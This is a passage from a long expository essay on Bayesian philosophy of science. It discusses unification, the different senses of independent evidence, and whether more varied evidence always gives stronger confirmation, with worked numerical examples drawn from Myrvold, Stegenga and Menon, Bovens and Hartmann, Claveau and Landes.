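The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2004 that Myrvold had left out an important difference between theories that give phenomena a common origin and theories that just assert the phenomena are connected. Lange compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in separate packets with the hypothesis that it doesn't but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about one another, but according to Lange, Einstein thought the phenomena supported the first more strongly.

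*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unification. In mutual-information unification, a hypothesis makes items of evidence more informative about one another. In common-origin unification, it explains them by a shared source. A hypothesis can do either without the other, and Myrvold argues that only mutual-information unification adds to the support that the evidence gives the hypothesis.

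His example is two records of ten coin flips, both reading HHHTTHTHHT. Someone may have flipped one coin ten times and written the results down twice, or there may have been two coins, in which case the chance of a match was 1 in 1,024. The match therefore multiplies the odds of one coin against two by 1,024. Someone who initially gave the one-coin hypothesis a probability of 1% should now give it about 91%.

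A third hypothesis is that there were two coins *and* their results happened to match. It predicts the match with certainty, so it gets the same boost as the one-coin hypothesis. But it was initially 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, and the boost only makes it equally probable. We are right to find it implausible, but because its prior probability was low, not because the records support it less. Myrvold says the same about Lange's coincidence hypothesis.

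Another of Lange's examples goes the other way. Suppose a disease causes two symptoms independently, so that among people with the disease, having one symptom doesn't make the other more likely. A patient with both symptoms could have this disease or a pair of diseases that each cause one symptom. The single disease gives the symptoms a common origin, but Myrvold says that if the symptoms are equally likely either way, which diagnosis a doctor should prefer depends on how common the diseases are. If all three diseases are unrelated and each affects one person in 1,000, the single disease is 1,000 times as likely as the pair. But if each disease in the pair affects one person in ten, and the single disease still affects one in 1,000, the pair is ten times as likely.

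Myrvold seems to be right about this. If two hypotheses give all the evidence the same probability, the evidence can't change the odds between them, however much better one explains it. Explanation may still be useful in practice. Peter Lipton suggested that people who are bad at estimating probabilities can often do better by asking which hypothesis would explain the evidence best. Myrvold accepts this as a rule of thumb that needs correcting when it conflicts with the probabilities.

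None of this refutes van Fraassen, though. Lange's coincidence hypothesis starts with a low probability because it includes the claim that light does not come in packets. Someone who believes only that observations come out as if there were molecules, and leaves open whether there are any, makes a weaker claim than the molecular theory. The theory entails that claim, so the claim is at least as probable as the theory.

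In *Discussion*, Forster agrees that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories, but thinks it is valuable because it makes predictions more accurate. He and Elliott Sober had argued earlier that theories with fewer adjustable numbers are less likely to mistake random errors in the data for real patterns. Myrvold had already replied that this advantage shrinks as the data improve, while the support from unification does not. Perrin's case seems to favour Myrvold here, because more exact measurements would have made the agreement more impressive.

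Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, think Myrvold's view of evidence is too narrow and should include observations outside the area a theory is meant to cover. This affects which evidence we put into the calculation, but the identity holds whatever we put in.

*Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* raises a more awkward problem, arguing that the leading Bayesian accounts violate the principle that two logically equivalent bodies of evidence must be equally unified. In the two-device example, we could replace the two reports with the single statement "both devices read 7". U would then disappear, because there would be nothing left to unify. The probability of H would still rise from 20% to 71%, but all the support would come from a single item. So U depends partly on how we divide the evidence, and only the total support is unaffected. This is a good reason not to treat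 U as a property of the theory alone. It matters less if we want to know what a second measurement adds to the first, because that question already divides the evidence in two.

### How dependent measurements can be independent

This may seem to conflict with the earlier rule about independence. The two newspaper reports counted separately because, once we knew whether the company was bankrupt, reading one would not help us predict the other. Yet the two devices support H because, if H is true, we can predict either device's report from the other's.

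The conflict disappears once we separate the hypothesis that there *is* a common quantity from the value of that quantity:

first report ← value of the quantity → second report

While the value is unknown, the first report is evidence about the value, and so about the second report. Once the value is known, the first report gives no further information about the second. Suppose the devices work properly 80% of the time and there are ten possible values. If we assume H but don't know the value, a report of 7 from the first device raises the probability that the second will report 7 from 10% to about 68%. If we also know that the value is 7, that probability is 82% whatever the first device reports.

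We can also get the ratio of 10 by multiplying, as we did earlier. Suppose again that the devices never make mistakes, and let H7 be the hypothesis that both measure one quantity *and* that its value is 7. Each report of 7 is certain if H7 is true and has a probability of 1/10 if the devices are unconnected, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. Because the reports are independent given H7, the two together have a ratio of 100. But before the reports, H7 is only a tenth as probable as H, since the value could be any of ten numbers, so the ratio for H is a tenth of 100, which is 10.

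Myrvold makes the same point about fully specified theories. If we assume a version of Copernicus's system that specifies every period, it entails both figures for Mars, so we can't learn anything about one from the other. The unification appears only when we leave the periods unspecified. Similarly, Myrvold shows that a common cause can screen off two effects from each other in each particular case, even though the hypothesis that there is such a cause leads us to expect the effects to be correlated.

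Requiring measurements to be unconditionally independent would therefore be a mistake. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach rejects this requirement for scientific results in general, because one result often makes another more likely even when the methods are suitably diverse. For example, anyone who took the existence of molecules seriously should have expected Perrin's second result to be close to his first.

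We need the measurements to be connected only through the quantity they are supposed to measure. If someone had set the second device by looking at the first, its reading would be no better as confirmation than a second copy of the *Herald*.

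## What "independent evidence" can mean

Philosophers have used "independent" for at least five relations between items of evidence. Two devices that measure the same quantity, for example, are dependent in one sense and independent in another. In the table below, E1 and E2 are two items of evidence and H is the hypothesis they bear on.

| Kind of independence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | Learning E1 does not change the probability of E2. |
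| Conditional | Learning E1 does not change the probability of E2 for someone who already knows that H is true, or for someone who already knows that it is false. |
| Reliability | Learning that the source of E1 is unreliable does not change the probability that the source of E2 is. |
| Confirmational | E1 gives H the same support whether or not we already know E2. |
| Ontic | E1 and E2 rely on different materials, instruments or theories. |

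"Ontic independence" is Stegenga and Menon's term. It depends on how people obtained the evidence, while the other kinds are all matters of probability.

### Why good witnesses should be correlated

Unconditional independence is the simplest of these, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach once proposed a measure of the diversity of evidence based on it. Stegenga and Menon borrow a counterexample from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, about newspaper and radio reports of the same baseball game. Someone who reads that the home team won should expect to hear the same on the radio. If the two reports were uncorrelated, at least one reporter could not have been following the game.

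Elliott Sober examined this kind of case in 1989, with H describing a cause and E1 and E2 two of its effects. If knowing whether H is true screens off the effects from each other, a little algebra gives

P(E1 and E2) − P(E1) × P(E2) = P(H) × P(not H) × [P(E1 | H) − P(E1 | not H)] × [P(E2 | H) − P(E2 | not H)]

The left-hand side is how much more often the two effects occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For the *Herald* and the *Courier*, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. The share of rumours that appear in both papers is 10.4%, compared with 7.8% if their reports were unrelated.

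If each item supports H, both square brackets are positive, so the items must be correlated. The correlation disappears only if one item has no bearing on H, or if we were already certain whether H is true. Requiring both conditional and unconditional independence therefore means that at least one item cannot support H.

Unconditional independence doesn't guarantee extra support either. In the earlier medical example, doctors prescribed two drugs independently of each other. Each prescription was good news about the patient's chances, but together they were very bad news.

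### Four conditions that guarantee more support

Stegenga and Menon set out four conditions on two items of evidence:

1. P(H | E1) > P(H)
2. P(H | E2) > P(H)
3. P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)
4. P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | not H)

Conditions 1 and 2 require each item to support H alone. Conditions 3 and 4 together are conditional independence.

If all four hold, the pair supports H more than either item does. Conditions 1 and 2 mean that each item has a likelihood ratio above 1, and conditions 3 and 4 let us multiply the two ratios, as we did for the newspapers. Multiplying two numbers above 1 gives a number larger than either, so the pair leaves H more probable than either item would alone. (This assumes that neither item makes H certain, since nothing could then raise its probability further.)

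Stegenga and Menon credit this argument to Sober and add a longer proof that doesn't rely on likelihood ratios. Suppose someone who knows E1 learns E2, and this doesn't raise the probability of H. For that person, E2 must have been at least as probable if H is false as if H is true. But conditions 3 and 4 mean that knowing E1 doesn't change either of these probabilities. So the same is true for someone who doesn't know E1, and E2 alone would not support H, which contradicts condition 2.

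The conditions become much harder to meet when there are more than two hypotheses. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson 1985) considers three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If conditions 3 and 4 hold for every hypothesis, then for each one, at most one item of evidence can change its probability. The proof shows that the conditions make the items unconditionally independent, which, as we have seen, leaves at least one of them with no bearing on the hypothesis.

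Johnson gives the example of two instruments with unrelated errors measuring a length. As with the two devices earlier, their readings are independent once we know the length, say 7 cm. If we know only that it is *not* 7 cm, the readings are still correlated, because both instruments respond to whatever the length is. Johnson recommends keeping condition 3 for each hypothesis and dropping condition 4. We can then still multiply likelihood ratios to compare 7 cm with 8 cm, but not to compare 7 cm with all other lengths taken together.

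Condition 3 can fail too. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine that jurors are more lenient in sunny weather. Even if we know that the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote to acquit suggests that the sun is out, which makes it more likely that the next juror will also vote to acquit. To restore independence, we would have to take as given the weather and anything else that affects more than one juror.

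### When a second item counts in full

Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* develops an idea that comes partly from the philosopher C. S. Peirce. On this account, two pieces of evidence are independent if each gives H the same support whether or not we know the other.

Conditional independence implies this kind of independence if we measure support by the likelihood ratio, but not if we measure it in percentage points. The *Herald* report raised the probability of bankruptcy from 20% to 43%, or 23 points, and the *Courier* report alone would have done the same. Coming after the *Herald*, though, the *Courier* raised it from 43% to 69%, or 26 points. Schupbach explains in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that Fitelson uses the implication to test measures of support. By his test, if two items are conditionally independent,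 a good measure should assign each the same support whether or not the other is already known.

The implication doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose the two newspapers share a printing works, and a strike there stops both from printing business news on one day in three. On the other days, each reporter separately confirms 90% of the true rumours and 30% of the false ones, so the rates over all days are still 60% and 20%. The reports are no longer conditionally independent, because anyone who sees the story in the *Herald* knows there is no strike. Now 54 of the 100 true rumours and 24 of the 400 false ones appear in both papers. But a reader who sees both reports should give the rumour a probability of 54/78, or 69%, exactly as before.

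The strike does no harm because it keeps true and false stories out of the papers in the same proportion. A shared influence weakens the combined evidence only if it increases agreement on false stories by a larger factor than agreement on true ones, as the hoaxer who fooled both papers did. So a shared influence alone doesn't show that we have counted the same evidence twice.

Much good evidence falls short of full confirmational independence. Schupbach's example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, which scientists explained by the movement of molecules. Once observers have seen several kinds of pollen jiggle in water, seeing another kind jiggle supports the molecular explanation less than it would have at the start, though it may still give some support.

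### Sources that fail separately

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that different methods of detecting something should have independent chances of failure. Schupbach sets out the argument for this. If each of n methods fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that they all fail is pⁿ. For three methods that each fail 10% of the time, that probability is 1 in 1,000.

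That figure is the probability, before anyone has seen the results, that all three methods will fail. The probability that they are wrong once they agree can be much higher. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and three tests for it each independently give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Out of 10 million people, 1,000 have the disease, and 729 of them test positive on all three tests. About 10,000 people without the disease also test positive on all three. Someone with three positive results therefore has only about a 7% chance of having the disease.

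Reliability independence leads to conditional independence when each report depends only on whether H is true and how reliable its source is, and the sources' reliability is unrelated to H. If the sources share a fault, conditional independence usually fails.

This helps to answer a recent objection from Hudson (2026), who argues in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* that conditional independence is far too easy to achieve. Once we assume that a claim is true, Hudson reasons, the result of an experiment doesn't change the probability of getting the same result from a trivially altered repeat. Scientists could then raise the support for a claim to its upper limit by repeating much the same experiment many times, which is not how strong scientific support comes about.

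However, a repeat with the same equipment usually violates condition 4. Suppose a chemical test always reads positive when a poison is present, and a working kit reads positive 10% of the time when the poison is absent. One kit in five is faulty and always reads positive. A single positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. A second positive from the same kit raises the ratio only to 4.8, and further repeats can't raise it above 5, because there is a one-in-five chance that the kit is faulty. A second positive from a different kit would raise it to nearly 13, if a fault in one kit doesn't make a fault in the other more likely.

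Hudson also suggests that repeats can agree because of common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim. That seems right, and it is a reason to check for such causes before assuming conditional independence. But it doesn't show that conditionally independent results give no more support together than one gives alone.

Conditionally independent sources don't necessarily fail independently, at least if "failure" means getting a particular story wrong. If we count silence about a true rumour as an error, each of our original reporters gets 40% of the true rumours wrong and 20% of the false ones, or 24% overall. Learning that the *Herald* got a story wrong makes it more likely that the rumour was true, since errors are more common with true rumours. The probability that the *Courier* also got it wrong therefore rises from 24% to 27%, even though the two reporters never speak.

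### Why different instruments are not enough

Scientists often can't estimate these probabilities, but they can usually see whether two methods use different equipment. Ian Hacking argued that we can trust a feature seen through several kinds of microscope because the processes involved are "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Many philosophers have assumed that combining evidence of this sort always strengthens the support for a hypothesis.

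Stegenga and Menon invented their murder mystery to show that it isn't. If there are 100 suspects from La Jolla and 100 from elsewhere, their percentages give these numbers:

| | Blond with type A blood | Blond only | Type A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Jolla | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Each clue alone favours La Jolla, but the two together count against it, because the two features usually occur apart in La Jolla and always occur together elsewhere.

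Blond hair alone is evidence that the culprit is from La Jolla, but it becomes evidence against this once the detective knows the culprit has type A blood. Of the suspects with type A blood, only a third of those from La Jolla are blond, compared with all of those from elsewhere. If conditions 3 and 4 had held, 36 suspects from La Jolla and 16 from elsewhere would have had both features, and the two clues together would have raised the probability that the culprit is from La Jolla to 69%.

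Reliability independence wouldn't have prevented the detective's mistake either, since the hair test and the blood test could both be perfectly accurate. The mistake arises because hair colour and blood type are linked among the suspects, even once we know where the suspects come from. Stegenga and Menon suggest one possible cause, a La Jolla gang that chooses its members by both features.

A defender of ontic independence might reply that that link keeps the two clues from being independent in this case. Stegenga and Menon think this reply gives up most of the original idea. A light microscope and an electron microscope are different instruments whatever anyone uses them to study. If we also have to consider the hypothesis and the details of the case before calling two results independent, we are close to asking for conditional independence.

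Whether sources are independent depends on the hypothesis, as a case of Hudson's shows. Ten witnesses report the same licence number for a car, but the driver has a trick plate that can display a false one. The witnesses may be independent sources about the number displayed, but not about the car's real number, since all their reports depend on whether the plate was genuine. If one plate in 1,000 is a fake, and fakes look just like real ones, agreement among any number of witnesses can't raise the probability that this plate is genuine above 99.9%.

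Using two instruments of the same well-tested design can also be harmless, for the same reason that a shared reliance on wave optics is. Ontic independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conditional independence, though it is still worth having when a shared method might be faulty.

### Two cases of a hidden shared step

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes found what looked like a new structure inside bacteria, a bag-shaped piece of membrane. Philip Fitz-James named it the mesosome and thought it was an organelle, a working part of the cell. The evidence appeared varied. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James preserved the bacteria with several techniques, saw mesosomes through both light and electron microscopes, and reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Other researchers purified mesosomes from several species and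 tried for years, into the 1970s, to find out what they did.

Most scientists eventually concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new ways of preserving bacteria. Schupbach, citing work by Sylvia Culp, notes that whether the structures appeared depended on how the sample was prepared. Stegenga and Menon say that Fitz-James's lines of evidence relied on the same preparation technique. Using a second microscope gave little protection against this problem, because a structure created during preparation would be visible under both.

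Some results had disagreed with Fitz-James's conclusion from the start, but researchers attributed this to differences in experimental setup. This is a common danger with arguments from agreement, because if scientists dismiss the results that don't fit as products of a faulty method, the remaining results will agree whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Historians and philosophers disagree about how biologists corrected the mistake. Culp emphasises that mesosomes failed to appear across different methods of preparation. Robert Hudson argues that biologists were persuaded less by agreement between methods than by one method they considered more reliable than the rest. On either view, the fault could have been in the preparation.

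Avery, MacLeod and McCarty's experiments on DNA had a similar weakness, but their conclusion was correct. They were studying how dead virulent bacteria could make living harmless bacteria virulent. Most biologists expected the active substance to be a protein, because proteins were known to vary greatly and DNA was thought to be a repetitive structural material.

The substance's composition, molecular weight, absorption of ultraviolet light and movement in an electric field were all characteristic of DNA. Enzymes that break down proteins and RNA, a related nucleic acid, had no effect on its activity, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed that activity.

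An impure sample containing a little active protein, as the critics suspected, could have passed all four chemical and physical tests, so in this dispute the four together provided little more evidence than one alone. The critics also answered part of the enzyme evidence by suggesting that a coating of nucleic acid might have protected the protein from the enzymes meant to destroy it. The result with the DNA-destroying enzyme is harder to dismiss, since removing the DNA should have left an active protein behind, unless the protein needed the DNA or the enzyme damaged both.

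So all six tests relied on the same purification step, but some were more vulnerable to an impurity than others. How much a shared step weakens each result depends on how likely that result would be if the step had gone wrong.

Avery's critics could identify the doubtful step straight away, but with mesosomes this took much longer, and researchers did a great deal of work on the structures in the meantime. To avoid a bottleneck, biologists would first have had to realise that their ways of preparing bacteria might all produce the same false structure.

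Stegenga and Menon acknowledge that their four conditions guarantee only that two items of evidence support a hypothesis more than one does. The extra support may be small, and it may not justify believing in the atoms or organelles that the hypothesis describes. They also concede that experimenters will rarely be able to verify all four conditions, because doing so requires knowing how often the two results occur together when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The detective could find this out by counting from a complete list of suspects, but Fitz-James had no such list and could not know how often two preparations would both show mesosomes if bacteria had none.

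## Whether more varied evidence always supports a hypothesis more

If two items of evidence each support a hypothesis and are conditionally independent, together they support it more than either does alone. But this doesn't settle whether two items of different kinds support it more than two of the same kind. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things equal. The philosopher John Earman called this a "truism of scientific methodology" in 1992. Ten years later Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions, and philosophers have since argued about how common these are and which assumptions produce them.

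A fair test of whether varied evidence supports a hypothesis more requires each item in the varied set to be as strong, taken alone, as each item in the less varied set. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, liken this to testing the advice to diversify investments, where it would be unfair to compare a varied set of bad investments with an unvaried set of good ones.

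### The textbook argument

Earman, and also Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, defended the thesis by looking at how far one result leads people to expect the next. Suppose that H guarantees both E1 and E2. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E1 and E2) = P(H) / [P(E1) × P(E2 | E1)]

The more E1 leads someone to expect E2, the larger the bottom of the fraction is, and the less the pair supports H.

For example, suppose H has a probability of 10% and E1 has a probability of 50%. Learning E1 raises the probability of H to 20%. If E2 comes from repeating the same experiment, it may now be 90% likely, and learning it raises the probability of H only to 22%. If E2 comes from a different experiment and is only 60% likely, learning it raises the probability of H to 33%.

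This argument is valid, but few hypotheses guarantee their evidence. For instance, a patient with a disease may still test negative for it. Without the guarantee, the top of the fraction becomes P(H) × P(E1 and E2 | H). Repeating the same experiment can make the top larger as well as the bottom, and then the argument no longer shows which pair of results supports the hypothesis more.

### Instruments that answer at random

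Bovens and Hartmann's model has a hypothesis, a testable consequence of it, and an instrument that reports whether the consequence holds. Suppose the hypothesis is that a mine has polluted a lake, the consequence is that there is mercury in the fish, and the instrument is a mercury meter:

pollution → mercury in the fish → reading ← reliability of the meter

The meter is either reliable, in which case it is always right, or unreliable, in which case it is no better than a coin toss with a weighted coin. The model has five numbers:

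- h, the probability that the hypothesis is true
- p, the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is true
- q, the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is false
- r, the probability that the instrument is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report

In one of their cases h is 0.5, p is 0.9, q is 0.1, and r and a are both 0.2. Among 10,000 such lakes, each with its own meter, half would have mercury in the fish. Of the 2,000 reliable meters, 1,000 would read positive. Of the 8,000 unreliable ones, 1,600 would read positive, half of them at lakes with mercury. A positive reading therefore raises the probability that the meter is reliable from 20% to 38%, because unreliable meters read positive less often than reliable ones, and it raises the probability of pollution from 50% to 65%.

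Now someone takes a second reading of the fish with the same meter. All 1,000 reliable meters read positive again, but only 320 of the 1,600 unreliable ones do. Among the 1,320 lakes with two positive readings, 76% have a reliable meter and 88% have mercury in the fish. The probability of pollution is now 80%.

If the second reading comes from a different meter, 776 lakes get two positive readings, and 84% of them have mercury. The probability of pollution is 77%, lower than when both readings come from one meter. Each meter still has only a 46% chance of being reliable, because neither has been checked with a repeat reading.

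The textbook argument is right that, after one positive reading, a second is less surprising from the same meter (51% likely) than from a new one (30%). But polluted lakes also produce two positive readings more often with one meter (21% of the time) than with two (12%). Using one meter instead of two makes a pair of positive readings 1.70 times as likely overall and 1.78 times as likely if the lake is polluted, so two positives from one meter are slightly better evidence of pollution than one from each of two meters.

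Bovens and Hartmann prove that, when both readings concern the same consequence, two instruments are better than one exactly when

(1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1/2

The left-hand side is the probability, before anyone takes a reading, that the instrument is unreliable and would read negative. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. One instrument can therefore support the hypothesis more than two only if it is more likely than not to be unreliable and, when unreliable, reads negative more often than positive. Meeting both conditions isn't always enough, and one instrument gives more support than two in about 15% of all the combinations of a and r.

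When two readings concern different consequences, taking both from one instrument can support the hypothesis more than using two instruments, even if the single instrument is probably reliable. This tends to happen when the consequences are common whether or not the hypothesis is true. A reliable instrument is then likely to give two positive reports, so such reports do more to build trust in it.

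### Instruments that are stuck

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable instruments as random. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, two readings from the same meter share its unreliability, but a faulty meter may still read positive the first time and negative the next. Claveau assumed instead that an unreliable source has a constant bias, so it always reports positive or always reports negative.

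In the lake example, 1,600 of the 8,000 unreliable meters are now stuck on positive and 6,400 are stuck on negative. A first positive reading still raises the probability of pollution to 65%. But a meter that has read positive once will do so again, so a second reading from it adds nothing. Positive readings from two separate meters still raise the probability to 77%, because each meter takes only one reading, and an unreliable meter is equally likely to give a single positive reading whether it is stuck or random.

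Two meters are therefore better than one in this case. Claveau found that this holds for all parameter values, as long as we compare fully separate sources with a single shared one.

The right model depends on the fault. A loose wire might make a meter's readings random, while bad calibration will produce the same error each time. The mesosomes that biologists saw in bacteria seem closer to Claveau's model, since a preparation method that creates a false structure will tend to create it again.

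### Testing a second consequence

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. Someone who has found mercury in the fish could next test the mud. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier combine this kind of variety with variety of sources, which gives four structures. They keep Claveau's assumption that unreliable sources are stuck, and use α for the probability that an unreliable source is stuck on positive. In the table below, b is α(1 − r), the overall probability that a source is stuck on positive.

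| Sources | Consequences | Likelihood ratio of two positive reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | (pr + b) / (qr + b) |
| Two | One | (pr² + 2prb + b²) / (qr² + 2qrb + b²) |
| One | Two | (p²r + b) / (q²r + b) |
| Two | Two | (pr + b)² / (qr + b)² |

(Claveau and Grenier print these ratios the other way up, with the probability of the reports if the hypothesis is false on top.)

The numerator of the first fraction covers the two ways to get a pair of positive reports when the hypothesis is true. Either the source is reliable and the consequence holds, or the source is stuck on positive. With one source and two consequences, a reliable source gives two positive reports only if both consequences hold, so p becomes p². The probability that the source is stuck on positive is still b.

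Claveau and Grenier prove that using two sources always gives more support than using one, whether the sources report on one consequence or two. But testing two consequences instead of one sometimes gives less support.

In their main example r is 0.75, α is 0.33, p is 0.33 and q is 0.01, and the hypothesis starts at 50%. So the meter is fairly trustworthy, and mercury is rare in the fish of clean lakes, but two thirds of polluted lakes have no mercury in their fish either. The same figures apply separately to the mud. The four structures then give these results:

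| Sources | Consequences | Likelihood ratio | Probability of pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 3.7 | 79% |
| Two | One | 17 | 94% |
| One | Two | 2.0 | 67% |
| Two | Two | 13 | 93% |

Testing the fish twice with one meter leaves the probability of pollution at 79%, the same as after a single positive reading. Testing the fish and then the mud with that meter lowers it to 67%, even though both readings are positive.

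To see why, imagine 10,000 polluted lakes and 10,000 clean ones. In each group, 825 lakes have a meter stuck on positive. Reliable meters find mercury in the fish of 2,475 polluted lakes and 75 clean ones. The first reading is positive for 3,300 polluted lakes and 900 clean ones, so 79% of the lakes with a positive first reading are polluted.

Next, the same meters test the mud. Of the lakes where a reliable meter found mercury in the fish, only 817 of the 2,475 polluted ones and about one of the 75 clean ones also have mercury in the mud. But the stuck meters all read positive again, so 1,642 polluted lakes and 826 clean ones have two positive readings. Among lakes with only positive readings, the polluted share therefore falls to 67%, and the share with a stuck meter rises from 39% to 67%.

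A second genuine positive would have been unlikely even if the lake was polluted, while a stuck meter was certain to give a second positive, so bias explains the second reading better. Bovens and Hartmann had found the same effect in their model, where a second positive report from the same instrument about a different consequence can reduce confidence in the hypothesis.

### How common these reversals are

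With one stuck or reliable source, testing a second consequence gives more support than testing the first one again exactly when

rpq + b(p + q − 1) > 0

The first term is always positive, so the condition can fail only if p + q is less than 1. In that case p is less than 1 − q, which means the consequence is less likely to appear when the hypothesis is true than to be absent when it is false. Claveau and Grenier point out that this isn't unusual. In medicine, p corresponds to a test's sensitivity, the proportion of sick people who test positive, and 1 − q to its specificity, the proportion of healthy people who test negative. According to a review they cite, the specificity of screening tests is higher than their sensitivity more often than it is lower.

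The same requirement applies when there are two separate sources. In another of their examples, r is 0.5, α and p are both 0.25 and q is 0.01. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 66%. A positive report from a second source raises it to 85% if both reports are about the same consequence, but only to 79% if they are about different ones. After the first report, the probability that the first consequence holds is 43%, and the probability that the other holds is 17%. A positive report about the second consequence is therefore more likely to be due to bias.

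Claveau and Grenier calculate that testing one consequence is better than testing two for 28% of the possible combinations of p, q, r and α when the reports share a source, and for 18% when they have separate sources. These percentages are not estimates of how often scientists meet such cases, which would depend on the values these parameters tend to have in practice.

The reversals in the 28% are also more serious than those in the 18%. With a shared source that is either reliable or stuck, repeating the same test adds nothing, so in every reversal a second positive report on a different consequence lowers the probability of the hypothesis. With separate sources, a second positive report always raises the probability, but in the 18% it raises it less than a report on the same consequence would have.

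### Sources that are partly independent

Real sources are often only partly independent. The same research team might use two kinds of apparatus, or two teams might rely on the same false assumption. Consequences can also be partly independent. Claveau and Grenier's example is a warm year in both the Canadian Prairies and Eastern Europe. Climate change makes warm years in both places more likely, but El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, can do the same.

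Claveau proposed a scale of independence, δ, which runs from 0 for a single shared source to 1 for two fully separate ones. If each source has probability r of being reliable, he set the probability that both are reliable at r to the power of 1 + δ, which gives r when δ is 0 and r² when δ is 1. He used the same rule for the probability that both sources are stuck on positive and the probability that both are stuck on negative.

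On this scale, more independence sometimes means less support. Support is always higher at δ = 1 than at δ = 0, but it can fall over part of the range as δ increases. In Claveau's original model, this happens only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so he suggested that the thesis might rest on an unstated assumption that sources are reasonably trustworthy. Claveau and Grenier show that the thesis can fail even with this assumption. When the two sources report on different consequences, support can fall as independence increases however reliable the sources are, and this happens in about 12% of the parameter space.

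Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the scale is at fault. Suppose a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable, an unreliable source has a 90% chance of being stuck on positive, and δ is 0.2. Claveau's rule gives a probability of about −0.03% that the first source is reliable and the second is stuck on positive. Probabilities can't be negative, so no pair of sources could fit this description.

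Landes replaces the scale with a simpler one, λ, on which the probability that both sources are reliable is

(1 − λ) × r + λ × r²

The other joint probabilities are averages of the same kind. It is as if the sources were fully separate with probability λ and were otherwise a single source. Landes proves that if support is higher at λ = 1 than at λ = 0, it never falls as λ increases from 0 to 1. This is because the probability of two positive reports if the hypothesis is true changes at a constant rate as λ increases, and so does the probability if it is false. The ratio of the two therefore can't switch between rising and falling.

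Landes concedes that some of Claveau's reversals involve no negative probabilities, and he attributes these to the peculiar path the scale takes between its two ends. One case he plots supports this explanation. Each source has a 5% chance of being reliable, an unreliable source is stuck on positive 80% of the time, and the sources report directly on the hypothesis. Two positive reports raise an even-odds hypothesis to 51.6% if δ is 0, but only to 51.4% if δ is 0.1.

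At δ = 0.1, Claveau's rule implies that in 83% of the pairs in which only the first source is reliable, the second is stuck on *negative*, although only 20% of unreliable sources are normally stuck that way. The rule therefore leaves out most of the pairs in which a reliable source and a positively biased one would both correctly report that the hypothesis is true. There is no reason to expect this merely because two sources are slightly independent.

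Claveau and Grenier's scale for consequences has a related problem, because the probability of each consequence changes along the scale. If p is 10% at both ends, it is about 8.9% in the middle, so other things are not equal. An averaging scale like Landes's would avoid this and, for the same reason as before, would produce no new reversals.

Two sources could still be related in the odd way that Claveau's rule requires, and Landes says he has studied only one alternative scale and only pairs of reports. His argument also doesn't affect the 28% and 18% figures, because they compare fully shared consequences with fully separate ones and don't depend on a scale.

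### Sources with random error and partial bias

In all the models so far, a reliable source never makes a mistake, and an unreliable source's reports don't depend on the truth at all. Osimani and Landes use less extreme sources in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. Their reliable sources make random errors. Their biased sources' reports depend partly on the truth, but are positive more often than those of reliable sources, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Osimani and Landes have in mind drug studies funded by a company that wants the drug to succeed.

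Suppose a reliable trial gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. A biased trial gives a positive result for every drug that works and for 30% of those that don't. Each research team is equally likely to be reliable or biased, and the drug starts with a 10% chance of working. Two positive trials by one team raise that chance to 66%, and two by separate teams raise it to 75%. Variety helps here because a single biased team can produce both results.

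In this model, one source is better than two only if

false-positive rate / true-positive rate

is lower for a biased source than for a reliable one. It doesn't matter how likely the sources are to be biased. For the reliable trial, the ratio is 5/80, or 6.25%. Since the biased trial detects every drug that works, its false-positive rate would have to be below 6.25%, and it must be above 5% for the trial to count as biased at all. (Osimani and Landes's own example puts the upper limit at 21%, but it mixes up the two kinds of error, using a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%.)

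Within this narrow range, a positive result from a biased trial is better evidence than one from a reliable trial. The advantage of using one team is also tiny. If the biased trial's false-positive rate is 5.5%, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of about 297 with one team and 294 with two.

The advantage can be larger if reliable trials often miss drugs that work, but the condition is the same. People who worry about bias don't usually have in mind a "biased" source whose positive reports are better evidence than a reliable source's. According to the abstract of Osimani and Landes's full article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), the thesis fails in a considerably smaller area than in the earlier models. It holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

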